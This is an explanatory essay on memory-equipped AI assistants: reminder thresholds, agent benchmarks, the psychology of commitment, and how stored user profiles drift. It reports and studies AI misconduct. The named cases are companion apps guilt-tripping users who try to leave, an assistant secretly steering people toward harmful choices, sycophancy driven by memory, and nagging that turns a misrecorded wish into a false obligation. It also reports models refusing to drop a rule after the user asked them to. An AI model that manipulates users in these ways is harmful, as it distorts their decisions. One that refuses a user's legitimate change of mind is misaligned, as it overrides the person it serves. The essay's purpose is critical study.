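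The Sunday reminder passes easily because she asked for it. She has already decided that she wants the message, so the assistant shouldn't recalculate p each week and skip a Sunday when she seems busy. But she asked for only one reminder each Sunday, so a second at nine in the evening would need its own justification.

The threshold also changes with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when someone is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that a missed offer of help does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers it.

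### Asking first

The assistant could also ask Maya before starting something like weekly reminders to practise her Spanish. If it starts them without asking and she doesn't want them, she might put up with eight before turning them off.

| | Cost if she wants reminders | Cost if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| start them | 0 | 8 |
| ask first | 1 | 1 |
| do nothing | 4 | 0 |

The average loss is 8(1 − p) for starting, 1 for asking and 4p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore best when p is below 25%, asking when it is between 25% and 87.5%, and starting without asking when it is higher. With these numbers, the assistant would say nothing about training for a marathon that Maya only dreams of, ask once about practising for classes she plans to take, and set up the Sunday reminders without asking.

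The rule is only as good as the values someone assigns to the harms it weighs. A designer who treated unwanted messages as harmless would set W to zero, which would also lower the threshold to zero. LookOut's users could change these values themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

### One wrong label, 26 messages

Suppose that in November the assistant mistakenly stored Maya's wish as the fact "The user is training for a marathon." Every Sunday it considers asking about her progress. It estimates that most people who are training would like to be asked, so it puts p at 70%, just over the threshold of 67%, and sends the message. After six months it has sent 26 messages because of that one mistake.

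Even if an estimate of 70% means that about three messages in ten are unwanted, those messages aren't spread evenly among users. Someone who is training may welcome nearly all 26 messages, while Maya wants none.

Her silence should have stopped the messages almost at once. Say that people who want such messages ignore 40% of them, and people who don't want them ignore 90%. After Maya ignores the first one, the estimate should fall to

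(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.28 / 0.55 ≈ 51%,

which is below the threshold. After a second it would be 32%. But this works only if the software records that she didn't answer. If it reads the same record each Sunday and nothing else, its estimate will be 70% every time.

Replying could make things worse. If Maya types "Haha, not yet", the assistant may store "The user has not yet started marathon training", which sounds even more like a plan. The messages also add mentions of marathons to her history, and a system that measures importance by counting mentions could treat them as a sign of how much she cares.

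Unwanted messages also make useful ones less likely to work, because people who receive too many reminders may stop reading them. This is often called reminder fatigue. If Maya mutes the assistant because of the marathon, she also loses the Sunday reminder and the one about her sister. W should therefore rise with each message she ignores. If the fifth is three times as bad for her as the first, the threshold for asking about her training rises from 67% to 86%.

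### Remembering at the right moment

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something you intended to do at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in AI agents using a simulated week based on Virtual Week, a board-game-style test that psychologists use to study ageing. At each of 80 steps, the agent reads a short scene, chooses how to carry on with the day and decides whether any outstanding task is due. The week contains 81 scored tasks, such as taking antibiotics at breakfast or sending an email at 11:50, and 74 decoys. Eleven updates cancel, replace or reschedule tasks. The agent sees the clock and ten other sources, such as an inbox, only if it checks them.

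The researchers ran eight models in eight setups and scored them by F1. In the best setup, which averaged 65.1%, the agent could switch on a "heartbeat", a periodic nudge to check the hidden sources. The abstract gives that average as the score of an agent using GPT-5.4, but the detailed results show that it covers all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in this setup, the highest score of any run.

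Setups that caught more of the tasks that depended on the clock generally also took more wrong actions.

| Setup | Clock tasks done on time | Wrong actions per model in the week | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to-do list | 45% | 17 | 62.8% |
| no help | 46% | 25 | 60.0% |
| optional heartbeat | 55% | 22 | 65.1% |
| automatic heartbeat every 30 minutes | 60% | 61 | 57.8% |
| majority vote of three sub-agents | 68% | 82 | 37.2% |

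For the user, 61 wrong actions would mean almost nine a day. The trade-off isn't strict, since the optional heartbeat did better than no help on both counts. But checking more often mostly led agents to act more often, whether or not anything was due.

The tasks most like Maya's plans were among the hardest. No setup completed more than 47% of the tasks affected by an update, or more than half of those that the agent heard about on one day and had to do on another, and Maya's assistant has to remember her plans for weeks.

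F1 also sets a threshold for when to act. If an agent takes S actions and D tasks are due, then F1 = 2TP / (S + D), where TP is the number of correct actions. Another action with probability p of being correct adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current F1. An agent scoring 65% gains by acting on anything it thinks is at least 33% likely to be due. That threshold would be too low for asking about marathon training and too high for the hospital trip. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well on this test would need to reset the threshold for each kind of message.

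Pro-Memory, a system described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has since reduced both kinds of error. It keeps a list of pending intentions, each with its goal, any condition for acting, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When something happens, a model decides for each relevant intention whether to act, wait or check a missing fact, or whether the user has already achieved or withdrawn the goal.

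On PM-Bench, Pro-Memory scored between 70% and 76% with five different models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 70% of tasks on time, compared with 43% for the same model without memory, and false alarms fell from 18 to 8 over the week. It beat the best rival memory system by about 4 points on average. With the two Claude models, Pro-Memory received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day, but its rivals didn't. Without this feedback, it still led by about 2 points in repeated tests.

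One example shows how similarity search can cause nagging. An agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time, but the call is later cancelled. Two of the rival systems retrieved the right memory whenever something related came up, and proposed calling too early. One of them proposed the call again after the cancellation. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the intention. It also removes one-off intentions after acting on them, and false alarms rose when Bei and colleagues turned that removal off.

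Offering unrequested help is harder. On a second benchmark of 233 events from coding and writing sessions, a language model standing in for the user rejected between 32% and 44% of Pro-Memory's offers. A real user would also remember earlier offers she hadn't wanted.

Both studies largely take the intention as given. PM-Bench tells the agent what its tasks are. Pro-Memory has to identify intentions from instructions and from needs for which it finds enough evidence, but neither benchmark tests whether it mistakes a wish for a plan. If it did, its good memory would be a disadvantage, because it keeps an unresolved intention pending however long the user goes without mentioning it. That suits the Spanish classes, but it could keep a marathon it had mislabelled as a plan on the list for years. Its rule that a missing condition is no reason to act gives some protection, since "one day" doesn't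 specify a condition.

### Do reminders help people act?

Maya might tolerate a few unwanted messages if the assistant helped her do what she had decided to do. Psychologists have tested several ways of helping people do this and report the results as effect sizes, which give the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

The most effective method is to have people make an if-then plan, such as "If I've finished dinner on Tuesday, then I'll fill in the enrolment form." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an effect size of 0.65, which means the average person with such a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. Psychologists have run at least 642 tests, with average effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated.

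An assistant could ask Maya when she'd like to enrol and remind her then, which is probably more useful than asking every week. But an if-then plan helps people do something they already intend to do. Asking "When will you do your first training run?" would help someone who has entered a race, but asking Maya would skip the decision about whether to run at all.

Simply asking people about a behaviour can also change it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In the original 1980 study, 31% of people who first predicted whether they would do something socially desirable later reported doing it, compared with 4% of those who made no prediction. Later estimates are much smaller. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2016) found an average effect of 0.24 in 116 tests. *The question-behaviour effect*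 (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) included a wider range of questions and found 0.14 in 94 tests.

| Tests included by Wilding and colleagues | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| all | 94 | 0.14 |
| questions asked face to face | 42 | 0.23 |
| questions asked by computer | 15 | 0.10 |
| physical activity | 4 | 0.22 |
| randomised controlled trials | 22 | 0.07 |
| low risk of bias | 27 | 0.07 |

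The last two rows are the most reliable. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.07 raises the share to about 53%. So asking "How is the marathon training going?" is unlikely to get anyone running, and the small value of M for that message in the first table seems reasonable.

A question can also push people in a direction they don't want. In three laboratory studies with 302 participants, Wilding, Conner and colleagues found that questions about snacking led people to eat more of both healthy and unhealthy snacks (*Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*). An assistant that asks Maya at eight whether she means to leave her work email alone tonight might make her slightly more likely to open it.

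People may also resist reminders. "Have you enrolled yet?" could easily provoke reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be taking away a free choice. Wilding and colleagues cite studies in which people with negative attitudes to a behaviour did less of it after answering questions about it. Reactance may not be the cause, because a question can also remind people that they dislike the idea. Either way, repeated questions could put Maya off something she was unsure about.

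*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, a review of experiments, recommends setting goals publicly but "without drawing attention to goal commitment". An assistant that wrote "Remember, you committed to this" would ignore the second half of that advice.

The first half conflicts with a well-known finding that people act less on an intention once someone has noticed it. In the first experiment in *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009), 49 psychology students each wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them or said that the page was there by mistake and would be thrown away. Students whose intentions stayed private later reported acting on each one on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for the others (an effect size of 0.60). In the second experiment, law students who had said they would make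 the most of educational opportunities could work on practice cases for about 45 minutes. Those whose answer the experimenter had noticed stopped about four minutes sooner than the others.

Gollwitzer and colleagues' explanation is that a student who wants to be a lawyer feels a little more like one when somebody acknowledges her plans, so she feels less need to do the work. In the third experiment, the effect appeared only among aspiring clinical psychologists who were strongly committed to that career, and that comparison was based on 13 people.

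The four experiments had between 24 and 63 participants each, so the effects could easily be overestimates. In a blog post, *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, the researcher Glessmer (2025) looked for later studies that would settle the matter and found no clear answer. The experiments and the review can both be right, since the experiments concerned goals about who someone wants to become, while the review covered goals of many kinds. It is also unclear whether an acknowledgement from an assistant feels like one from a person. The evidence is too weak to justify keeping quiet about people's plans, but it is one more reason not to answer a daydream about running a marathon in Berlin with "You're going to be a marathon runner!"

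### How often, in what words and when to stop

A designer could start from a default for each kind of record and let users change it.

| Kind | Messages the assistant may send unasked |
|---|---|
| wish | none |
| option under consideration | none, unless a deadline is about to settle the matter |
| plan | one, before a date that affects it |
| promise | one, in time for her to keep it or warn the other person |
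| self-reported fact | none; the assistant applies it when it is relevant |
| standing instruction | as many as she asked for |

These limits apply to each record, so a user with forty plans could still receive forty messages. The assistant also needs an overall limit, such as one uninvited message a week. If several messages qualify, it can choose the one with the greatest expected benefit, p × M − (1 − p) × W. With the earlier numbers, this is 7.4 for the hospital reminder and 0.5 for the enrolment one. If both came up in the same week, the assistant would send the hospital reminder and mention enrolment only if Maya started a conversation. Reminders she has requested shouldn't count towards the limit.

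When Maya is already talking to the assistant, it should answer her question before bringing up anything else. LookOut waited before offering help, and Horvitz found that users wanted a longer delay after longer emails, because they were still reading.

The message should give Maya useful information without asking her to account for herself, as in "Enrolment for the Spanish course closes on Friday". "You said you'd start Spanish. Have you enrolled yet?" contains less information and sounds like a reproach. Words such as "still" and "yet" often sound reproachful, as do counts of missed weeks. If Maya might wonder why she is getting the message, the assistant can add "You mentioned in November that you planned to take it", which also lets her correct the assistant if it is wrong.

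An assistant should stop reminding a user after one refusal. When a user said "no", "nah", "not now" or "go away" to LookOut, its animated character nodded and disappeared. If the user didn't respond, it waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and left. Horvitz wanted it to behave like an "intuitive, courteous butler". An assistant with memory will talk to the user again, so it should also store the refusal with the record it applies to, so that it isn't lost when the memory is rewritten. It should treat an ignored message as a refusal too. If Maya says "not now", it can remind her once more at a time she chooses.

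Even after Maya says "Stop reminding me about Spanish", the assistant should tell her if a dinner invitation clashes with her class. It should also apply such requests to closely related subjects. If a user asks not to hear about marathons, for example, it shouldn't message them about a half marathon.

Users also need controls that they can find before they lose patience. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" works on one subject at a time, after the assistant has raised it. A setting that allows only requested reminders would prevent unwanted ones, and a slightly looser setting could add reminders about promises and deadlines. LookOut also had a manual mode in which it never interrupted. Users could choose to have a small red tick appear on its icon whenever it would otherwise have interrupted, and they could point at the icon to see what it would have done. An assistant could similarly keep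 a list of things it might have mentioned, which Maya could open whenever she liked.

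## When a person's own words are used to press them

In March, Maya tells the assistant that work has improved and she may stay in her job after all. It replies, "But you said you were leaving in the spring." She hadn't forgotten that, so the reply gives her no new information and makes staying look like a lapse she has to explain. A reply like this can put pressure on a user the first time, whereas too many reminders wear a user down over weeks.

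### Why "you said you would" moves people

In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their home listing every household product in it. Of the women who heard this request alone, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In a second experiment, 17% of residents agreed to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving.

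Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. The original groups had only 19 to 36 people each. When Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled fifteen years of follow-up studies, they found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

What happens to Maya is more like a technique called low-balling. Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues (1978), in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance*, asked students to take part in an experiment at seven in the morning. Of those who heard the time at the start, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. Of those who agreed first and only then heard the time, 56% still agreed and 53% turned up. Burger and Caputo (2015) reviewed the research and found the effect reliable.

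Cialdini and colleagues found that low-balling worked only when people had made the first decision freely. Burger and Petty (1981) found that it depended on the same person making both requests, which suggests that people feel they owe something to whoever heard them say yes. Unlike a human salesperson, who may change jobs, an assistant with memory is always the one that heard the user say yes.

Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) tested a situation even closer to being told "you said you would, and you haven't". They had one group of students record a talk urging others to use condoms, then list the times they had failed to use one themselves. Afterwards 83% of that group bought condoms, compared with 33% to 50% of the other groups. The study included only 72 students.

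Why people act in line with what they said earlier is less certain. They may want to look consistent, or they may infer what sort of person they are from what they have said. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) found foot-in-the-door effects mainly among people who say they value consistency. Another explanation is that inconsistency is uncomfortable and people change their attitudes to relieve it. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this by rerunning a classic experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 people. If the explanation were right, people who freely chose to write an essay against their own opinion should have changed their minds more than those who had no choice, but they didn't.

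### From a wrong label to an obligation

Suppose Maya says "I'd love to run a marathon one day" and the assistant stores it as "The user is committed to running a marathon." Six months later she asks for ideas for a quiet Sunday, and it answers, "You committed to marathon training, so Sunday should be your long run."

That sentence contains two false claims. The first, that she decided to run, is the original recording error. The word "committed" added the second, that she is still bound by the decision, which would be false even if she had made a real plan.

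Maya may not object that she never said so. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in Sweden fill in a questionnaire about moral principles. A trick clipboard then reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. They had given their real answers only minutes before, whereas Maya would have to recall a passing remark from half a year ago and contradict software that she knows keeps records.

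The low-ball results suggest the opposite, since Maya never made the free decision that the technique relies on. If she remembers the conversation about her knee, "you committed to this" will probably just irritate her. People who don't trust their own memory are the most vulnerable to this pressure. The simplest protection is to show the user her original sentence and its date whenever the assistant relies on it.

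### Is it manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. One traditional answer is that it bypasses reason, as a subliminal advertisement would. But many manipulators give their victims bad reasons, and someone who acts on a lie may be reasoning perfectly well.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making without her knowing. This definition explains much of what is troubling about targeted advertising, but a guilt trip can work even on someone who fully understands what is happening.

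In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle proposes that a manipulator tries to give someone faulty attitudes, such as a false belief, a feeling that doesn't fit the facts, or attention to the wrong things. This account covers both lies and guilt trips. The table applies the three accounts to four messages.

| Message | Bypasses reason? | Hidden? | Induces faulty attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
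| "You planned to start Spanish. Enrolment closes on Friday" | no | no | no |
| "You committed to this marathon" (she didn't) | no, it gives her a false reason | the error is | yes, a false belief and undeserved guilt |
| "You've always dreamed of speaking Spanish. Two places left on this course" (the school pays for the message) | partly, by playing on longing | yes, unless it mentions the payment | yes, if the places are invented or the course is a poor one |
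| "You promised you'd come back tonight. I've been waiting" (a companion app) | partly, by playing on guilt | no | yes, guilt towards software that wasn't waiting |

Noggle's account does best on these cases because it covers the companion app, even though the app hides nothing. It also explains how accurate reminders can mislead. If Maya has said as many good things about her job as bad ones, and the assistant quotes only the bad ones, she ends up with a distorted view of her own opinion even though every quotation is accurate.

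The message about the course is the hardest to judge. Selling Spanish lessons to someone who wants to learn Spanish is fine. If the message said "Paid for by the school, and shown to you because you mentioned Spanish in November", neither the payment nor the reason Maya saw it would be hidden. With memory, though, the seller knows which wish to play on, and Maya told the assistant about that wish for other reasons.

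Noggle's account is hard to apply to the false marathon message because it depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, and an assistant working from a wrong label is only mistaken. Michael Klenk (2022) instead defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone aims for an effect without caring whether the method shows the other person the reasons she really has. A company that tuned its messages to get replies and never checked whether the messages were true would meet that definition, even if nobody intended to deceive. An honest labelling error in a carefully tested product wouldn't meet it, though Maya would feel the same pressure.

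### What experiments with chatbots have found

Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, already use guilt to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In more than a third, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by acting hurt, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this, so using these tactics is a design choice.

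They then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times, though from a low starting point, since people don't usually write much after that. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app.

Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with an assistant that was either neutral or secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62% moved towards the harmful option with the manipulative assistant and 36% with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made no noticeable difference, so a model may not need to be taught them.

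Neither study isolated the effect of quoting people's earlier words back to them. Researchers have observed memory systems storing remarks as firmer than they were, people defending opinions they never gave, and chatbots steering people's decisions. It is reasonable, but so far untested, to fear that an assistant would turn a misrecorded wish into a false obligation and that the user would then act on it. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by having an assistant give two groups the same advice, adding "you said you would" for only one, and comparing true, exaggerated and invented versions of what people had said.

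### When the user asks to be held to it

Some people want to be pressed. Suppose Maya tells the assistant about her rule against work email after eight and adds, "Hold me to it." If the assistant opens her inbox at nine without mentioning the rule, it has let her down.

People often put this kind of pressure on themselves with commitment devices, which make it harder or more expensive to go back on a decision. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference was still there in a surprise test at twelve months.

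These devices can also backfire. In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) let people in the Philippines choose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. More than half (55%) defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen, and most of them would have been better off without the plan.

The philosophical problem is whether the assistant should obey the Maya who made the rule or the Maya who wants her email. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to revoke it, whatever he says when he is older. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might well still feel bound to the young man she made the promise to.

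Maya's earlier self has a good claim too, since she made the rule calmly and with evenings like this in mind. But the later Maya knows things the earlier one didn't, such as that a colleague is in trouble, and she will have to live with the result. Reading her email also wouldn't seriously harm anyone else. The later Maya should have the last word, although her earlier self can fairly ask her to pause first.

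OpenAI has moved towards this answer. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, a user's later instruction generally replaced any earlier one it contradicted. Applied literally, this would mean that asking an assistant to "hold me to it" would have no effect, because the temptation always comes after the request. The October 2026 edition includes a case described in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The assistant breaks the rules if it goes straight to the order or flatly refuses. In the approved reply, it asks whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

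Current models may be too ready to refuse when a user asks to drop an earlier rule. In *The lighthouse*, EshAlora (2026) gave nineteen models a role-play with a rule that every reply must end in a fixed line, even if the user later asked to drop it. When the user stepped out of the story and asked to drop it, thirteen refused. This is weak evidence because each model was run only about once and the user had said in advance that any such request would be part of the story. But people who want help with a resolution also say "no exceptions, whatever I tell you", and they may mean it much less literally.

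Before agreeing to hold Maya to anything, the assistant should settle what she wants it to do, for how long, and how she can stop it. The record might read "Until 30 April, ask once before opening work email after eight. Maya can cancel at any time." She has to ask for this explicitly. "I really should stop reading email at night" isn't a request, and a request about email doesn't let the assistant hold her to Spanish or the marathon.

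At nine o'clock the assistant can say, "You asked me to check before opening work email after eight. Is tonight an exception?" If she says yes, it should open the inbox without complaining or bringing up previous exceptions. She may have chosen a ten-minute wait, which is fine as long as she can skip it in an emergency. She should be able to end the arrangement in one sentence, without giving reasons. If she wants a block she can't talk her way out of, a website blocker is a better tool, because it can keep her out without arguing with her.

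### What developers' rules and the law forbid

The 2025 edition of the Model Spec says OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "manipulation" or "undermining human autonomy". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new edition leaves these principles unchanged. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a commitment to optimise for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. An assistant that guilt-trips a user for saying goodbye would break that commitment.

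The narrower rules in the new edition are more useful for memory. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat a decision it predicts she would eventually make as one she has already made. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model must also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and not turn a one-off request into a standing preference. Maya did talk about running a marathon, so this would prevent "you committed to this marathon" only if the model recognises that "she has decided to" is an inference.

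Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example seems to be one of the better ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they get something from the friendship and not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Maya's email rule easily passes that test. But an assistant could abuse the test by deciding that Maya would, on reflection, endorse running a marathon. The document limits this by giving users the right to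 make decisions about their own lives and by describing paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

The constitution also allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to manipulate customers against their interests, for example with false urgency, so a language school couldn't have Claude invent the "two places left".

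Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban only applies if the techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

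An assistant that pressed Maya about a marathon because of a wrong label would almost certainly not break this law, but a companion app that used guilt to keep a lonely teenager up every night might. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the Spanish course better, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive selling to consumers without requiring proof of significant harm.

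## How a profile built from hopes misdescribes the user

An assistant can misdescribe Maya even if it never nags or presses her. It builds a user model from its records and uses that model for many kinds of answers, and one passing hope can come to dominate the model. When she asks for help choosing a hotel or a present, she probably won't notice that an old hope has shaped the answer.

### How Maya becomes a runner

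Suppose the assistant makes a small mistake in November, and each later step looks reasonable.

| Month | What happens | What the assistant adds to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| November | Maya says she'd love to run a marathon one day | "Interested in running" |
| December | She asks what to put on her Christmas list. The assistant suggests running gloves, and she types "Cute, thanks" | "Likes running gear" |
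| January | The software merges the two records | "Is a runner" |
| February | She asks for a weekend hotel. The assistant offers three near running trails, and she books the cheapest | "Prefers hotels near running trails" |
| March | She asks why she is so tired. The assistant suggests running less | "Tends to overtrain" |

Maya hasn't run once in these five months. All three hotels were near trails, so the assistant couldn't infer anything about running from her booking. By March the mistake is affecting the assistant's advice about her health. She may be sleeping badly or short of iron, but the assistant has suggested a cause that doesn't exist.

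Her replies to the assistant's own suggestions are weak evidence, but software can easily overcount them. Say the assistant starts with a 30% chance that Maya runs. Suppose 80% of runners would reply warmly to a running suggestion, and so would 60% of other people, out of politeness. One warm reply should raise the estimate only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

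A polite person is usually polite every time, so six warm replies may show little more than one. If the software treats them as six independent pieces of evidence, the estimate reaches 71%. The assistant also never learns she would have been just as warm about swimming, because it never suggests it.

A real plan can disappear in much the same way. Suppose Maya says "I'm starting Spanish classes in January" and the assistant files this as "Dreams of learning Spanish". In December it leaves the course fee out of her budget, and in January it helps her join a book group that meets at the same time as the class. Maya decides that the assistant is no use for Spanish and takes her grammar questions to another app. Her silence about Spanish then seems to confirm that she was only daydreaming. She is less likely to notice this error than the one about running, because it shows up only in what the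 assistant fails to mention.

### What real profiles contain

Hopes and wants make up a large part of what ChatGPT has stored about real people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who donated their chat histories. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. About half (52%) described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded a desire and 16% an intention, so desires made up about 38% of all memories and intentions about 8%. The "desires" category includes preferences and goals as well as wishes, so the study doesn't show how many were hopes like Maya's.

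A model compared the memories with the users' histories and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but not something the user said. Even a profile made entirely of accurate records can mislead. If it lists twenty things Maya would love to do and almost nothing she does, a model that reads it may infer that she is much busier than she is.

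Models also guess when they know little about a user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person went beyond what the facts supported. The rate was 59% on tasks that could not be done without guessing, such as describing the person's flat. It was 27% for choosing a present, which is probably a better guide to everyday requests.

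In a small follow-up, twelve models kept a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine added guesses at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier guesses. However, the follow-up used only two invented people, and the models had instructions to keep what they had already written.

### When memory distorts an answer

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether memories influence answers they shouldn't. All three test for sycophancy, which means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy.

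*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems using memories of what users believed, preferred or had chosen before. In one case, a user who associates Australia with Sydney asks what the country's capital is. On factual questions like this, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory, but 56% to 63% with the memory systems.

Another of their tasks is closer to the example of Maya's hotel. A user who normally chooses the cheapest way to travel is now travelling with tired parents, and someone has a painful knee, so the assistant should recommend a direct or accessible route. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% of such cases right when it read the whole conversation. Its score stayed within ten points of that with five of the memory systems, but fell to 28% with Mem0 and 33% with LightMem. With either of those two, it followed the old preference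 in only about a fifth of cases, so most of the errors had another cause. The systems may have lost details of the trip.

Better search wouldn't be enough to fix these problems. Xiang and colleagues traced the errors of a smaller model with three of the systems and found that 61% to 62% occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories and then asked questions. In 200 cases, the memories came from a different part of the user's life and had no bearing on the question. They distorted the median model's answers in 53% of these cases. The worst combination was memories about education with questions about health. In another 200 cases, where the memories included the user's beliefs or self-image, the median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 4% in the first set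 and 59% in the second.

These rates don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. But when they swapped in memories from other cases, distortion from unrelated memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of its earlier level, so it mattered which memories the models were given.

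*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions written for 20 users to measure over-personalisation, which includes bringing up irrelevant details, siding with the user and giving the same personal answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about the user has no personal details to bring up. But that doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini also became worse at resisting users' factual mistakes. Its score on those questions fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 38 with a memory system called MemU.

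Simple retrieval of past passages harmed performance less than systems that summarise the user did. GPT-4o mini scored 56 overall with simple retrieval and 40 with MemU, a summarising system.

None of the three benchmarks has a separate category for hopes.

| Benchmark | What the memories describe | Closest case to Maya's marathon |
|---|---|---|
| MemSyco-Bench | beliefs, preferences and past choices | applying a preference where it doesn't belong |
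| PersistBench | beliefs, personal attributes and unrelated parts of life | confirming how users see themselves |
| OP-Bench | interests and personal profiles | mentioning an interest nobody asked about |

The results are therefore weak evidence about a record that still reads "would love to run a marathon one day", since a model might treat that wording more cautiously. They apply much better once the assistant has rewritten the hope as "is a runner", because PersistBench and OP-Bench do test memories of personal attributes. In PersistBench, the questions that invited models to confirm users' self-image had a failure rate of 94.9%, the highest of the three common patterns of sycophancy.

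### Which Maya should the assistant serve?

Suppose the running suggestions work, and by summer Maya runs three times a week. The profile is now right, partly because the assistant acted on it when it was wrong. Researchers have studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the films, posts or products to show someone. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it is hard to know whether such a system has learned about its users or changed them.

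Two things can drift in such a feedback loop. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), it is the system's picture of a user's taste, which may stop matching what she really likes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), it is the user's interests themselves. If μ₀(a) is her interest in item a at the start and μₜ(a) her interest later, the total change is

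√( Σ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² ),

where the sum covers all items. If Maya's interest in running rises from 1 to 4 and her interest in Spanish falls from 5 to 1, the change is √(9 + 16) = 5. The paper calls the loop degenerate if this number can grow without limit. The formula measures how far she has moved, but not whether she is glad about it.

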